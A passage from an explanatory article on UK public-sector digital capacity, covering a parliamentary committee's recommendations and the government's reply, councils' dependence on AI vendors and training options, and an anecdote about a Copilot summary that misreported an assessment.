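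On staffing, MPs asked each department for a plan to reduce its share of contractors and asked the government for a clear path to a share of one in ten. They also wanted a Government Chief Digital Officer with the rank of permanent secretary, succession plans for senior digital posts, and tests of digital skill for future permanent secretaries. Resource budgets, which cover day-to-day costs such as salaries, fund between 43% and 46% of digital spending, and capital budgets for new projects fund the rest. The committee wanted resource budgets to fund 75% by the end of the current spending period. This less noticed recommendation could do more than any of those above, because departments could then pay permanent staff to maintain a system once the money for building it had run out.

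The government's reply was due on 20 July, the month it announced the end of DSIT, and came out in October. According to UK Parliament, the government agreed to develop a strategy against lock-in that would strengthen its own capacity and increase the use of open standards. It neither promised to use the Palantir break clause nor ruled it out, and it did not address the recommendation for a chief digital officer. It promised an action plan by the end of 2026 for a taskforce on outdated systems.

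Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of government IT, had predicted in June that few of the recommendations would become policy soon. He told Computer Weekly that select committees "shine a light; they don't drive change". He was partly right, since the government accepted the general aim but avoided the decision that had a deadline. The strategy may still matter if it includes numbers. In *The Scaling State* (2026), the think tank Re:State complains that government publishes digital strategies "like clockwork" but struggles to turn them into results.

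### Councils without a digital team

Few councils could staff a small version of i.AI. Only 2% of local public sector staff work in digital and data roles, compared with 6% across the public sector, according to the government's 2025 review. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 policymakers, practitioners and others who work with AI in public services. One described a market where a handful of specialist suppliers add their own AI to existing products and then charge councils to use it. Another said councils were "at the mercy of vendors" and could ask for changes but didn't know when they would come.

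Some councils build their own tools, for example for children with particular needs. One interviewee thought the councils working with universities were moving fastest, though those councils may have been stronger to begin with. The interviewees also suggested sharing, either through a national service or through groups of councils that train together and learn from each other's purchases. Extract shows that sharing can work for a common task. Central government builds and runs the tool and does most of the testing, so users need only enough knowledge of planning to check a draft.

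Council staff would still use AI if their employers turned down company courses. In one council, well over a thousand people a month were using ChatGPT, and interviewees described colleagues teaching themselves in secret and pasting in confidential case notes. A free course from Microsoft or Google would be better than that. This is the best objection to a strict policy of vendor-neutral training, because many public bodies have no other training to offer.

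Alternatives exist, but they are small or far away. InnovateUS teaches American public workers. Imperial College London runs AI Fundamentals programmes for civil servants, and staff from i.AI and the government's Evaluation Task Force joined a session there on how to tell whether an AI project is having the intended effect. That kind of teaching builds skill in judging AI. A council could use the free courses to learn a tool and spend its small training budget on skills that vendors have less reason to teach.

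One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described a social worker who asked Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary reported something completely different, which she noticed because she read it through. The person she was helping might otherwise have been given the wrong care plan.
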